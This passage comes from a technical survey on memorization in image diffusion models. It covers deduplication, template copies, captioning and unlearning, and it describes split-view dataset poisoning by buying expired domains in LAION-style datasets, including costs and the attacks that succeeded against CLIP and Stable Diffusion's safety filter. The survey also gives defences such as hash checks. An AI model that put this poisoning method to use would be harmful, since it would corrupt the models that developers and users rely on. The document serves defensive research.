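Deduplication reduces the weight of repeated images, but it doesn't limit how much a model can learn from a single one. Differentially private training does limit this. At each training step, it scales down any image's contribution that is larger than a set size, then adds random noise to the combined contributions. The finished model therefore depends very little on whether any one image was in the dataset.

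The privacy budget, ε, measures the strength of this guarantee. Adding or removing one image can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The guarantee applies to each dataset entry, and a picture with *k* copies has *k* entries. Applying the limit once for each copy raises the factor to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For a picture with 100 copies, even a strict budget of ε = 1 allows a factor of $e^{100}$, which is effectively no protection. A developer would still have to remove duplicates before training privately.

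When Nasr and colleagues tried this method on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with a privacy budget of about 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Training also failed when they only limited the contributions or only added noise.

Researchers have since made private training work, but the images are usually much worse. They often measure image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The ordinary CIFAR-10 models that Nasr and colleagues used for extraction scored below 4. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DPImageBench*, compared twelve private methods and found scores of 110 and 114 for two diffusion models trained only on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 10. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, lowered the score to 69.0 by training on simplified versions of the data before the full images.

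Larger pictures are harder still. In *DPImageBench*, the average score for face photographs worsened from 87.5 at 32 by 32 pixels to 218.4 at 128 by 128. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes even larger pictures, at 512 by 512 pixels.

Results are much better when a model trains first on public images without privacy protection, then on a smaller, sensitive set with it. The best model of this kind in *DPImageBench* scored 13.1 on CIFAR-10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this public training "currently almost essential" for complex tasks such as making high-quality images. Results still depend heavily on the method. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to CIFAR-10 and scored 24.6 with a privacy budget of 10, compared with 12.9 without privacy protection. An earlier method that adjusted more of the model scored 384.3, which means training had collapsed.

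Much of this quality may come from the public training. In *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on everyday web photographs and got a score of 12.8 with a strict privacy budget of 1. The model had scored 13.2 before fine-tuning, probably because its LAION training data contained many similar pictures. Their own method, which learns only the coarse structure of the private images, improved the score more on celebrity portraits, from 54.5 to 22.2 with a budget of 10, but only to 39.4 with a budget of 1.

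In all these experiments, the guarantee covers only the sensitive images added at the end. It doesn't protect the web images Stable Diffusion had already trained on, which are the ones researchers have extracted. Gong and colleagues refused to use LAION as public training data in their benchmark because of its privacy and copyright problems. To protect the scraped images, a developer would have to train privately from the start, which reduces quality the most.

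### Copies from deduplicated models

In May 2023, Webster compared models trained with and without deduplication. Webster had noticed that when a prompt leads to a copy, the image is already sharp after one step of noise removal, whereas an ordinary prompt gives only a blur at that point. Webster estimated that checking for this takes about 2,000 times less computation than generating 500 finished pictures for every caption, which made it possible to search the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION-2B.

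Webster counted three kinds of copy. An exact copy closely matches the training image paired with the caption. A retrieved copy closely matches a different training image, which Webster found by searching the dataset. A template copy matches a training image except in one fixed region, such as a furniture advertisement in which only the colour of the carpet changes. Webster detected template copies by masking the region that varies and comparing the rest.

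| Model | Deduplicated? | Exact | Template | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

Exact copies fell from 71 in version 1 of Stable Diffusion to almost none in version 2. Webster reports none for version 2 in the text but lists four in the table, a small difference compared with the overall drop. Template copies fell by only about half, to 21. An ordinary duplicate search doesn't count variants of a template as duplicates.

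The two versions also differ in other ways, including the network that processes the prompt, so this comparison isn't a controlled test. Stability AI later ran a before-and-after test for Stable Diffusion 3. Webster also used version 1 to shortlist the captions, so the search could easily have missed pictures that only a newer model copies. Webster tried only the 500 most promising captions from version 1 on DeepFloyd IF, and only about 100 on Midjourney, which required manual work. The low counts for these models are therefore minimums. Webster's detector also missed some obvious copies that were slightly cropped or distorted.

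OpenJourney and RealisticVision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further on new images. Both still copied pictures from the original training set, and RealisticVision produced more exact copies than the model it came from. Cleaning only the images used for later training doesn't remove what the base model has already memorised.

### Why OpenAI found no copies

OpenAI found no copies after deduplication, while Webster still found some in two deduplicated models. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. The same test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one image generated for each of 50,000 random captions, could easily have found no copies. The 94 images that Nasr and colleagues extracted appear roughly 100 times each in the training data, so they account for about 9,400 of its 160 million captions. A sample of 50,000 would include about three of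 these, with only one attempt at each. OpenAI's test was more sensitive, since the same prompts had produced a few hundred copies before deduplication.

The number of attempts matters because a prompt may produce a copy only occasionally. If it does so with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one copy in *n* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* = 2%, one attempt has a 2% chance of producing a copy, and 500 attempts are almost certain to produce at least one. But the test by Nasr and colleagues requires ten matching pictures, so it would flag such a prompt only about half the time. OpenAI compared its outputs with the training images, so it could detect a single copy if that copy ranked high enough for someone to inspect it.

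The studies also define a copy differently. OpenAI relied on people's judgement of the closest matches, whereas Nasr and colleagues relied mainly on pixel distance. If a generated advertisement differs from the original only in a carpet that fills a quarter of the picture, and each colour value there is off by 0.4, the distance for the whole picture is 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. That is above the cut-off of 0.15, so the picture doesn't count as extracted, even though three quarters of it is identical and Webster would class it as a template copy.

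Some of the gap may also be real. OpenAI removed even variants such as pictures of the same clock showing different times, while Stable Diffusion 2's developers used a perceptual hash, which can leave such variants in place. Outsiders can't measure how much this contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published DALL·E 2's training set.

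## Why copying survives deduplication

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 deduplicated its training data, but the model still copies images in ordinary use. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) generated images from 100,000 real users' prompts. They used SSCD to compare these images with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the generated images had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image.

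The true rate could be higher, because the comparison covered only about 40% of the training set and missed any copies of the rest. It could also be lower, because some of the matches were false alarms, such as plain textures, cartoons and pictures in a similar style. The measured rate is much higher than the one caption in 3,700 that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports for version 1.4, probably because an SSCD score of 0.5 also picks up partial copies. An output can match a training image that the prompt doesn't describe. One prompt described a flower made of fire, and the output matched a training image of orchids.

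### Captions that lead to one image

Many heavily duplicated pictures never show up in a model's output. Somepalli and colleagues searched 8 million neighbouring entries of LAION-2B and found about 50 pictures with at least 250 copies each. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 forty captions from each group of copies. The model reproduced some of these pictures, but only when the captions within the group were similar. Webster likewise started from pictures that the model had reproduced exactly, and found that they shared a caption with their duplicates more often than other heavily duplicated pictures did.

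The ideal model helps explain this. Its best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of training images, and once the model receives a caption, the average covers only the images with that caption:

$$\hat{x}(z,c)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}w_i(z)\,x_i}{\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}w_i(z)}$$

Here *z* is the noisy input, *c* is the caption, and the weight $w_i(z)$ is larger for training images closer to *z*. If 10,000 images have the caption "An image", the average includes all of them, and the starting noise determines which ones get the most weight. If only one image has the caption, the average has only one term, so the best guess is that image whatever the noise. This also fits Webster's observation that copied pictures are already sharp after one step.

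Real models only approximate this formula, so Somepalli and colleagues tested the idea with Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these photographs with four kinds of caption:

- the same caption, "An image", for every photograph
- a caption that named only the class
- a description written by BLIP, a captioning model
- six random word fragments, different for each photograph

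They then generated 4,000 images from each model and measured how similar each image was to its closest training image. They used the 95th percentile of these similarities as the model's score, to focus on the images most likely to be copies.

The model with one fixed caption copied least, and the model with BLIP descriptions copied most. Random captions were just as specific as the BLIP descriptions but led to less copying, so a caption's match to the picture matters as well as its specificity. These models were trained with the network that turns captions into embeddings frozen. Training that network too increased copying with every kind of caption, especially the BLIP and random ones.

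Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, studied how the model uses these keys. Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and divides its attention among them at every step. With ordinary prompts, over 80% of the attention goes to a start marker that carries no information about the prompt. The model needs to attend to the words only a little, mostly in the early steps when it lays out the picture. With memorised prompts, much more of the attention stays on a few particular tokens until the end.

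The tokens the model relies on depend on the kind of copy. For exact copies, it relies more on the tokens after the last word, whose embeddings summarise the whole prompt. This makes sense if the entire caption triggers the copy.

### Several captions for the same image

Somepalli and colleagues found that giving one picture many captions reduced copying, even though a unique caption may encourage it and each added caption could have become another prompt that reproduces the picture. They trained models on 10,000 LAION images, some of which appeared five times as often as the rest, and varied the captions.

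| Training data | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| No repeated images, one caption each | 0.638 |
| Repeated images with the same caption | 0.663 |
| Repeated images with different captions | 0.576 |
| Repeated images, with 20 extra captions for every image | 0.470 |
| No repeated images, with 20 extra captions for every image | 0.420 |

Repeated images with different captions led to less copying than unrepeated images with one caption each. The lowest copying scores came from giving every image 20 BLIP captions in addition to its original and choosing among them at random during training. Even with the extra captions, repeating images raised the score from 0.420 to 0.470.

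The likely reason is that a model has to learn the link between each caption and the picture separately, and training time is limited. If a picture has 100 copies under one caption, that pairing has a weight of 100, but if each copy has a different caption, each pairing has a weight of 1, the same as for a picture that occurs once. The new captions probably also share many words with the captions of other images, which makes each one less specific.

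The effect may differ in size for a large model. The models in the experiment saw each image about 160 times on average, far more often than a model usually sees an unrepeated image from a web dataset. Varied captions also somewhat reduced image quality when the researchers repeated images many times.

Captions and repetition don't explain all the copying. When no training images were repeated, the copied ones tended to be simpler, with fewer shades and less detail. The correlation between complexity and copying was modest, at about −0.3, but it fits with OpenAI's finding that the images DALL·E 2 copied were mostly simple vector graphics.

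### Product photographs with one changing part

A print-on-demand shop might photograph a person in a T-shirt once, then use software to add each of its designs to the shirt. Other shops may use the same photograph. The web then contains many pictures that are identical except for the design, and a duplicate search that compares whole images can treat them all as different.

The training error, however, is a sum over the parts of an image. For *k* pictures made from the same template, it splits into:

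$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell(x_j)=\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{\text{same}}(x_j)}_{k\text{ copies of one background}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{\text{changing}}(x_j)}_{k\text{ different designs}}$$

The model learns the background as if it were a picture with *k* copies, while each design has the weight of a single image. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, but each part of that version roughly corresponds to a part of the picture, so the same argument applies.)

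Webster's measurements fit this explanation. The training images behind template copies had relatively few duplicates when compared as whole images, but Webster thinks they would have many if the comparison ignored the parts that vary between them. This would explain why template copies fell by only about half between Stable Diffusion 1 and version 2, which was trained on deduplicated data, while exact copies almost disappeared.

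The captions follow a template too. A shop may list hundreds of rugs under names that differ only in colour or pattern. Ren and colleagues found that the model gives most weight to the words these captions share and little to the rest. The same prompt can therefore produce images that follow several templates. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Di, Lu and colleagues generated 20 images from each of 500 prompts known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images from a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images.

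Someone who knows nothing about the training data can therefore get a template copy by accident. Yarkoni and Livni (2025), in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, combined about 108 ordinary product names from shopping sites with simple descriptions, such as a colour or "Floral". Given these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced product photographs that they could trace to real shops. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop, and a user who just wanted a picture of a T-shirt would have no reason to suspect that the person exists. The attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had also recovered photographs of real people, but with prompts that named them.

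Some outputs combined parts of several photographs. In one, the model copied a tattoo from a real photograph but not the rest of the picture. Comparing whole images would probably miss the copied tattoo, because the two pictures are otherwise different.

Yarkoni and Livni tested whether templates could cause such copying by making their own. They photographed a coffee mug in three places, added 18 patterns to each photograph, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the 54 pictures. The model reproduced whole templates when they pasted the patterns on crudely. When they used realistic patterns on stock photographs, it copied individual objects and mixed the backgrounds, but did not reproduce a whole template. Prompts for a tea cup also produced pictures with similar backgrounds, although none of the training captions mentioned tea cups. The experiment shows that templates can cause copying, but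 with only 54 pictures it does not show how many variants that takes in a web dataset.

Newer models seem to copy templates less. Yarkoni and Livni still found examples in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, but the copying was weaker than in older models. Di and colleagues found little copying when they ran their 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3. Both tests relied mainly on prompts that had caused copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they could easily have missed pictures that only a newer model had memorised.

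Even SSCD is unreliable at detecting template copies at its usual threshold of 0.5. Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand and compared them with 498 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy. At that threshold, SSCD correctly separated template copies from new images only 66% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught 99% of the template copies while wrongly flagging 1% of the new images. That is a good result with 498 possible matches, but searching billions of images would produce far more false alarms.

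One method for detecting copying separates the main subject from the background and compares each part on its own. This can show whether the model copied the subject, such as an artwork, or just a plain backdrop, which is usually less harmful. The choice of parts still matters, because the method could miss a small copied detail such as a tattoo.

### How long a model can train before it copies

Even without duplicates or templates, a model starts to copy if it trains for long enough. Bonnaire and colleagues measured when this happens by training models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest.

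One image generator needed about 100,000 training steps to make good faces, whatever the size of its dataset. The number of steps before it began copying training images grew with the dataset, at about 300 steps per image. With 330 images, it would therefore start copying at about the same time as it learned to make good faces, while with 32,768 images, it could train for almost 10 million steps before copying began.

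The number of times a model has seen each image doesn't by itself determine when it starts copying. The researchers tested this by training some models on the entire dataset at every step. After any given number of steps, these models had all seen each of their images equally often, but those with more images started copying later. Repetition had seemed a plausible explanation because the other models used at most 512 images per step, so 300 steps per image worked out to about 150,000 passes over the dataset, whatever its size.

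Bonnaire and colleagues think the delay comes from the order in which networks learn. For a large training set, the ideal guess has a smooth part, which would be almost the same for any large sample of faces, and a much more irregular part, which depends on the individual photographs. Networks tend to learn smooth patterns first, and the irregular part takes longer to learn as the number of photographs grows.

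Model size changes the timing too. Among networks with 1, 4 and 16 million adjustable parameters, each was twice as wide as the one before and started copying after half as many training steps, but it also needed only half as many steps to make good pictures. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily more likely to copy, as long as its developer stops training earlier.

The exact step counts won't apply to commercial models, because the networks studied were far smaller, took no captions, and were trained with a simpler method than most developers use. In tests on artificial data, both stages came much sooner with the usual method.

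### A bias that the held-out error misses

Developers often stop training when the error on held-out images reaches its lowest point. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's output can start getting closer to its training images before that point.

Researchers trained 15 models, each on a separate set of 1,024 small grey photographs of faces, and generated pictures from the same starting noise. While the models were learning what faces generally look like, their outputs became more alike. Later, the outputs began to differ, and some developed features from the nearest faces in their own training sets. The held-out error was still falling then and reached its minimum much later. The models weren't yet making near copies, and a standard test for copying flagged fewer than one output in a thousand on average.

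To see why the held-out error misses this, the researchers trained models on artificial sequences of 16 symbols, for which they could calculate the best possible guess exactly. The model gives a probability for each symbol at each position. For a single sequence, its error splits into two parts:

$$\ell=\underbrace{-\,p^{*}\cdot\log p_\theta}_{\text{error against the best guess}}\;\underbrace{-\,(x-p^{*})\cdot\log p_\theta}_{\text{effect of this particular sequence}}$$

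Here *x* is the true sequence, $p^{*}$ is the best possible prediction from the noisy input, and $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction. For new sequences, *x* equals $p^{*}$ on average, so the second part averages to zero. In training, however, the model trains on the same sequences repeatedly and can reduce the second part by favouring them. It can therefore get better at predicting new sequences while becoming biased towards the ones it trained on, and the held-out error shows only the improvement.

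The model learned simple patterns first, and the bias appeared when it reached patterns it had too few examples of. This biased stage was long with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000. The same might happen with subjects that have few pictures in a web dataset, even a huge one. Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't test this, or any large model that takes captions, so it's unclear how much the effect matters in practice.

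### Images that remain after removal

A developer who finds a copied image after training might try to remove it from the model by pruning, which sets selected weights in the network to zero. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, which select the weights that are unusually active when the model receives a memorised caption.

The researchers then searched for other inputs that would make the model produce each image again. A prompt reaches the model as an embedding, so they adjusted the embedding's numbers directly, including to values that no real prompt would produce. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.7. Without pruning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of the test images from their captions.

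| Stable Diffusion version | Pruning method | Copied from the caption | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image but left the image in the model. To check whether such a search could make a model produce any image at all, the researchers tried it on images that the model hadn't memorised. The same short search recovered almost none of them, and reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took at least ten times as many steps.

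For one image, the researchers also started the search from 100 random points, and every one led to a copy. Different embeddings that produced the same image activated different parts of the network, so the pruning methods would have removed different weights for each. This suggests that no small set of weights stores the image, although *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, does not entirely rule out such a set.

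Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, take the opposite view after pruning Flux models. Their method made the models much less likely to draw copyrighted characters and celebrities. But they tested it with prompts about those subjects, and the DoRI results show that a model can pass such a test and still retain the content. Drawing a recognisable character is also different from copying a particular training image.

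Retraining the whole network worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that reproduced a memorised image and trained the model to generate similar but different pictures instead. Afterwards, their search recovered only 2% of the images from version 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0, with no loss of image quality. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda also removed the images but badly damaged the model's output.

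This retraining works only for images the developer already knows the model has memorised. According to the researchers, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that cause copying. The method also targets copies of whole images. Other removal methods that Di and colleagues tested mostly prevented exact copies but left many copies of the main subject.

The search for hidden copies requires the target image and access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user is unlikely to recover an image this way by accident. Hidden copies matter more in models that anyone can download, because developers can't recall these models or control how people use them. If developers clean the data before training, they don't need to know which images the model will memorise or deal with the difficulty of removing them later.

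### What curators can do about each cause

Somepalli and colleagues recommend giving duplicated images several different captions. Recaptioning, in which a model replaces the scraped captions with new ones, isn't enough if each image gets only one, because a single detailed caption can make the generator even more likely to reproduce the image than the original caption did. In the Imagenette test, BLIP captions led to the most copying. The curator should therefore store several captions for each image, and the training program should choose one at random each time it uses the image.

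*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to keep these captions accurate. A program detects the objects in an image and writes captions naming the objects and their positions. It then chooses among the captions at random, favouring those that CLIP scores as a better match for the image. This might also help with product templates, since captions that mention a sofa or a window would have fewer words in common than a list of rug names.

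To find templates, curators need to compare parts of images as well as whole images, but comparing every pair this way would be far too slow. Di and colleagues needed 24 seconds on one graphics processor to compare an image with 500 others using their preferred measure. OpenAI's clustered search could require 4 × 10¹⁴ comparisons for 400 million images, which would take about 600,000 years at that speed. A practical search would first use embeddings to find images that might match, then compare only those part by part. Webster suggests a looser method such as SemDeDup for the first step.

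A looser search will also match images that aren't copies, so deleting every match would waste useful data. Somepalli and colleagues suggest keeping near-duplicates and varying only their captions, so a false match does little harm. They also recommend checking some groups by hand. Many photographs of the Eiffel Tower look alike, for example, and a developer may accept that a model reproduces a famous painting.

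The model developer decides how long to train. Limiting the number of passes over the data is a sensible precaution, even though Bonnaire's experiments show that the number of passes alone doesn't determine when copying begins. The developer should also count the copies that deduplication missed. A picture with 50 remaining copies appears 50 times in every pass, or 250 times in five passes. Dataset maintainers can help by publishing the groups of near-duplicates they find. Developers could then limit how often each group appears in training and test the finished model on those pictures before release.

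## Changing images after a dataset is published, 2023

A developer who downloads images from LAION's list of web addresses may receive different images from those the dataset's maintainers filtered. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developer see different images at the same address.

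### Buying lapsed domains

If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what every image address on it returns. Attackers had already bought the old domains of closed banks, and domains from which other websites loaded code, to steal data or spread malware.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions in a published dataset or add new addresses. But the dataset is public, so the buyer can see in advance which captions go with the images on that domain. The buyer also doesn't need to know when developers will download the images, because every download after the purchase will include the replacements.

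Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether it was for sale. The table shows seven of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
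|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (English) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The three oldest datasets, which contain photographs of faces, had the largest shares of images on expired domains. But even a new dataset can include expired domains. COYO-700M, a list of captioned web images much like LAION's, came out while the researchers were writing their paper. On the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed while its maintainers spent nearly a year collecting it.

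An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. That share is tiny, but an attacker who chooses domains by their image captions can concentrate on one subject, which may have few training images.

An attack like this affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received. They counted a download when one internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on those domains, including some from all six. At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains also had to be for that dataset. They found over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. (The researchers' own server returned only "not found" errors.)

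This count is probably too low for the largest datasets. Developers usually download only a selection from them, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with LAION-5B, and many such downloads would have failed the 90% test.

### Looking for a real attack

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. A domain reseller had bought it and returned an advertisement for any image request. Comparing exact files identified two more candidates, but their owners hadn't changed. The domain registrations had briefly lapsed, and the sites had saved their images again in a different form.

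For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP embeddings of the original images, so they compared these with the embeddings of images they downloaded later. They counted an image as changed if the similarity between the two embeddings was below 0.99. By April 2022, about five months after the dataset's release, 175 million images had changed by this measure, more than 40% of the dataset. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

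The figure of 175 million may overstate how many images the hosts had changed. By August it had risen to only 183 million, although hosts presumably kept changing images at much the same rate. CLIP similarity can also drop when two programs resize the same picture differently, so some of the 175 million images may have been counted only because LAION and the researchers processed the files differently.

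The search could also have missed a small attack, since it covered only a fraction of the domains with changed images. Looking for new owners wouldn't reveal an attacker who had broken into a website without buying its domain. The result is still good evidence against a large attack by 2022.

### Replacing 1,000 images

To test what such an attack could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. They replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with one unrelated picture, then did the same with nine other pictures and subjects. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting all the replaced images for a total of $1,000.

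A model trained on the same picture with 1,000 captions about apples may place the picture's embedding closer to "apple" than to a correct description. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures, although each one replaced only 0.00025% of the dataset. With so few targets, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%.

The researchers also tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4's safety filter block ten harmless pictures. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of forbidden concepts. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images that LAION's data labelled as unsafe, and the attack worked for nine of the ten.

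These results are for CLIP, so they don't show what the same replacements would do to an image generator. They still matter because developers use CLIP to select training images. LAION used it to filter captions, and *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP embeddings to remove explicit images from a pool of billions. A filter that uses a poisoned CLIP model could accept images it should reject, or reject harmless ones.

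Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to turn prompts into embeddings. This attack is probably less of a threat there, because it mainly changes how CLIP classifies one picture, not how it embeds the word "apple". Some newer generators don't use CLIP for prompts. The model that Aubin and colleagues trained in 2026 uses a language model.

The risk also depends on which CLIP model a developer uses. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a dataset it hasn't published, so nobody could have poisoned that model by changing images in LAION-400M. But other developers have trained CLIP models on LAION's public lists, and Gadre and colleagues compare several of these models.

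The poison in this test also contained many duplicates, with 1,000 copies of each picture. A developer who removed duplicates after downloading the images would have kept only one copy of each. Deduplicating the dataset before publication wouldn't have helped, because the addresses originally led to different images. An attacker might avoid deduplication after download by using 1,000 different pictures of the same thing, but Carlini and colleagues didn't test that.

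### Checking files against a hash

Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash with each address. The maintainer computes the hash $h_i=H(x_i)$ of the original image file $x_i$, using a function *H* such as SHA-256. When a developer downloads a file $x'_i$ from the same address, the download program keeps it only if:

$$H(x'_i)=h_i$$

There is no known practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a replaced image fails the check. But a match only shows that the file is the one the maintainer originally downloaded, so an image that an attacker had poisoned before then still passes.

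The hash also has to cover the image itself. An early release of LAION-5B included hashes of the text of each address and caption, which would still match after someone replaced the picture. The download program also has to compare the hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig published hashes of their images, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset could check them.

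The main drawback is that images changed for legitimate reasons also fail the hash check. A website may resize its images, compress them again or upload sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M by comparing the 2018 files with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although the search for attacks had found almost nothing suspicious in this dataset.

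A hash check would discard more than a fifth of LAION-400M even if only half of the 175 million differences were real changes by the hosts. It would also reject images with changes too small to affect their CLIP embeddings much.

Checking images by perceptual hash would keep many of these, because resizing and compression hardly change the hash. COYO-700M's maintainers publish one for each image. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that this method wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack.

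As a compromise, a developer could discard changed images only if the domain has a new owner, an approach based on the researchers' search for real attacks. This would keep images that the original owner had only resized. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into a website, and the researchers didn't test it as a defence.

### Which datasets have hashes

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

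Gadre and colleagues published CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images, for the DataComp project in 2023. They included a SHA-256 hash for each image, citing the poisoning research as the reason. Three other large web datasets released that year, after the first version of the poisoning paper, had no such hashes.

Most people who downloaded these datasets used a free program called img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check SHA-256 hashes. According to its PyPI page, *img2dataset* computes a hash for each file by default but compares it with the published one only if the user asks. The check also rejects some images that are still good, according to the same page. A developer who uses the default settings therefore gets no protection from the hashes, even if the maintainer has published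 them.

### Address lists and fixed copies since 2024

Large lists of image addresses remain in use, and LAION (2024) again published links and captions when it released Re-LAION-5B. In May 2025, US security agencies and their international partners issued guidance on protecting AI training data, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists web-crawled images and expired domains among the risks.

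For people who download these lists, missing images are a more obvious problem than replaced ones. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that only 98.3 million of the 128 million images in one version of CommonPool were still available. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 image-caption pairs from Re-LAION-5B and checked that each address still worked. To collect 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disasters and accidents, *Theia* (2026) used a program that rejected incomplete downloads and error pages saved as images, and replaced dead links with other addresses from the list. These checks find missing and broken files, but they would not detect an intact image that had replaced the original.

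Other maintainers now host the images themselves, so every developer receives the same files. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million images hosted this way, partly because other people can change what a web address returns. The maintainers could host the images because the sources had marked them as public domain or free of copyright restrictions. If someone reports a problem with an image, the maintainers can replace it with a similar one and record the change. *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, by Spawning, the company behind the dataset, explains that hosting the files allows such corrections while keeping results reproducible.

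In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) published about 100 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia, with licences that allow redistribution, as fixed files without the original addresses. One reason they gave was protection from poisoning through changed addresses. The files take up 12.9 terabytes. At the same average image size, LAION-5B would need about 750 terabytes as fixed files, and its maintainers would also have to deal with the copyright in billions of images.

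A fixed copy also preserves any poison present when it was made. Aubin and colleagues host all the images in their 2026 dataset, MONET, but about 62% of them came from web addresses listed in LAION and COYO. They downloaded the source datasets between 2022 and 2025, in some cases long after the original LAION crawl. If someone had replaced an image by then and the replacement passed the filters, everyone who uses MONET would now receive it. Checking LAION's published hashes during the download would have prevented this for the images those hashes cover.

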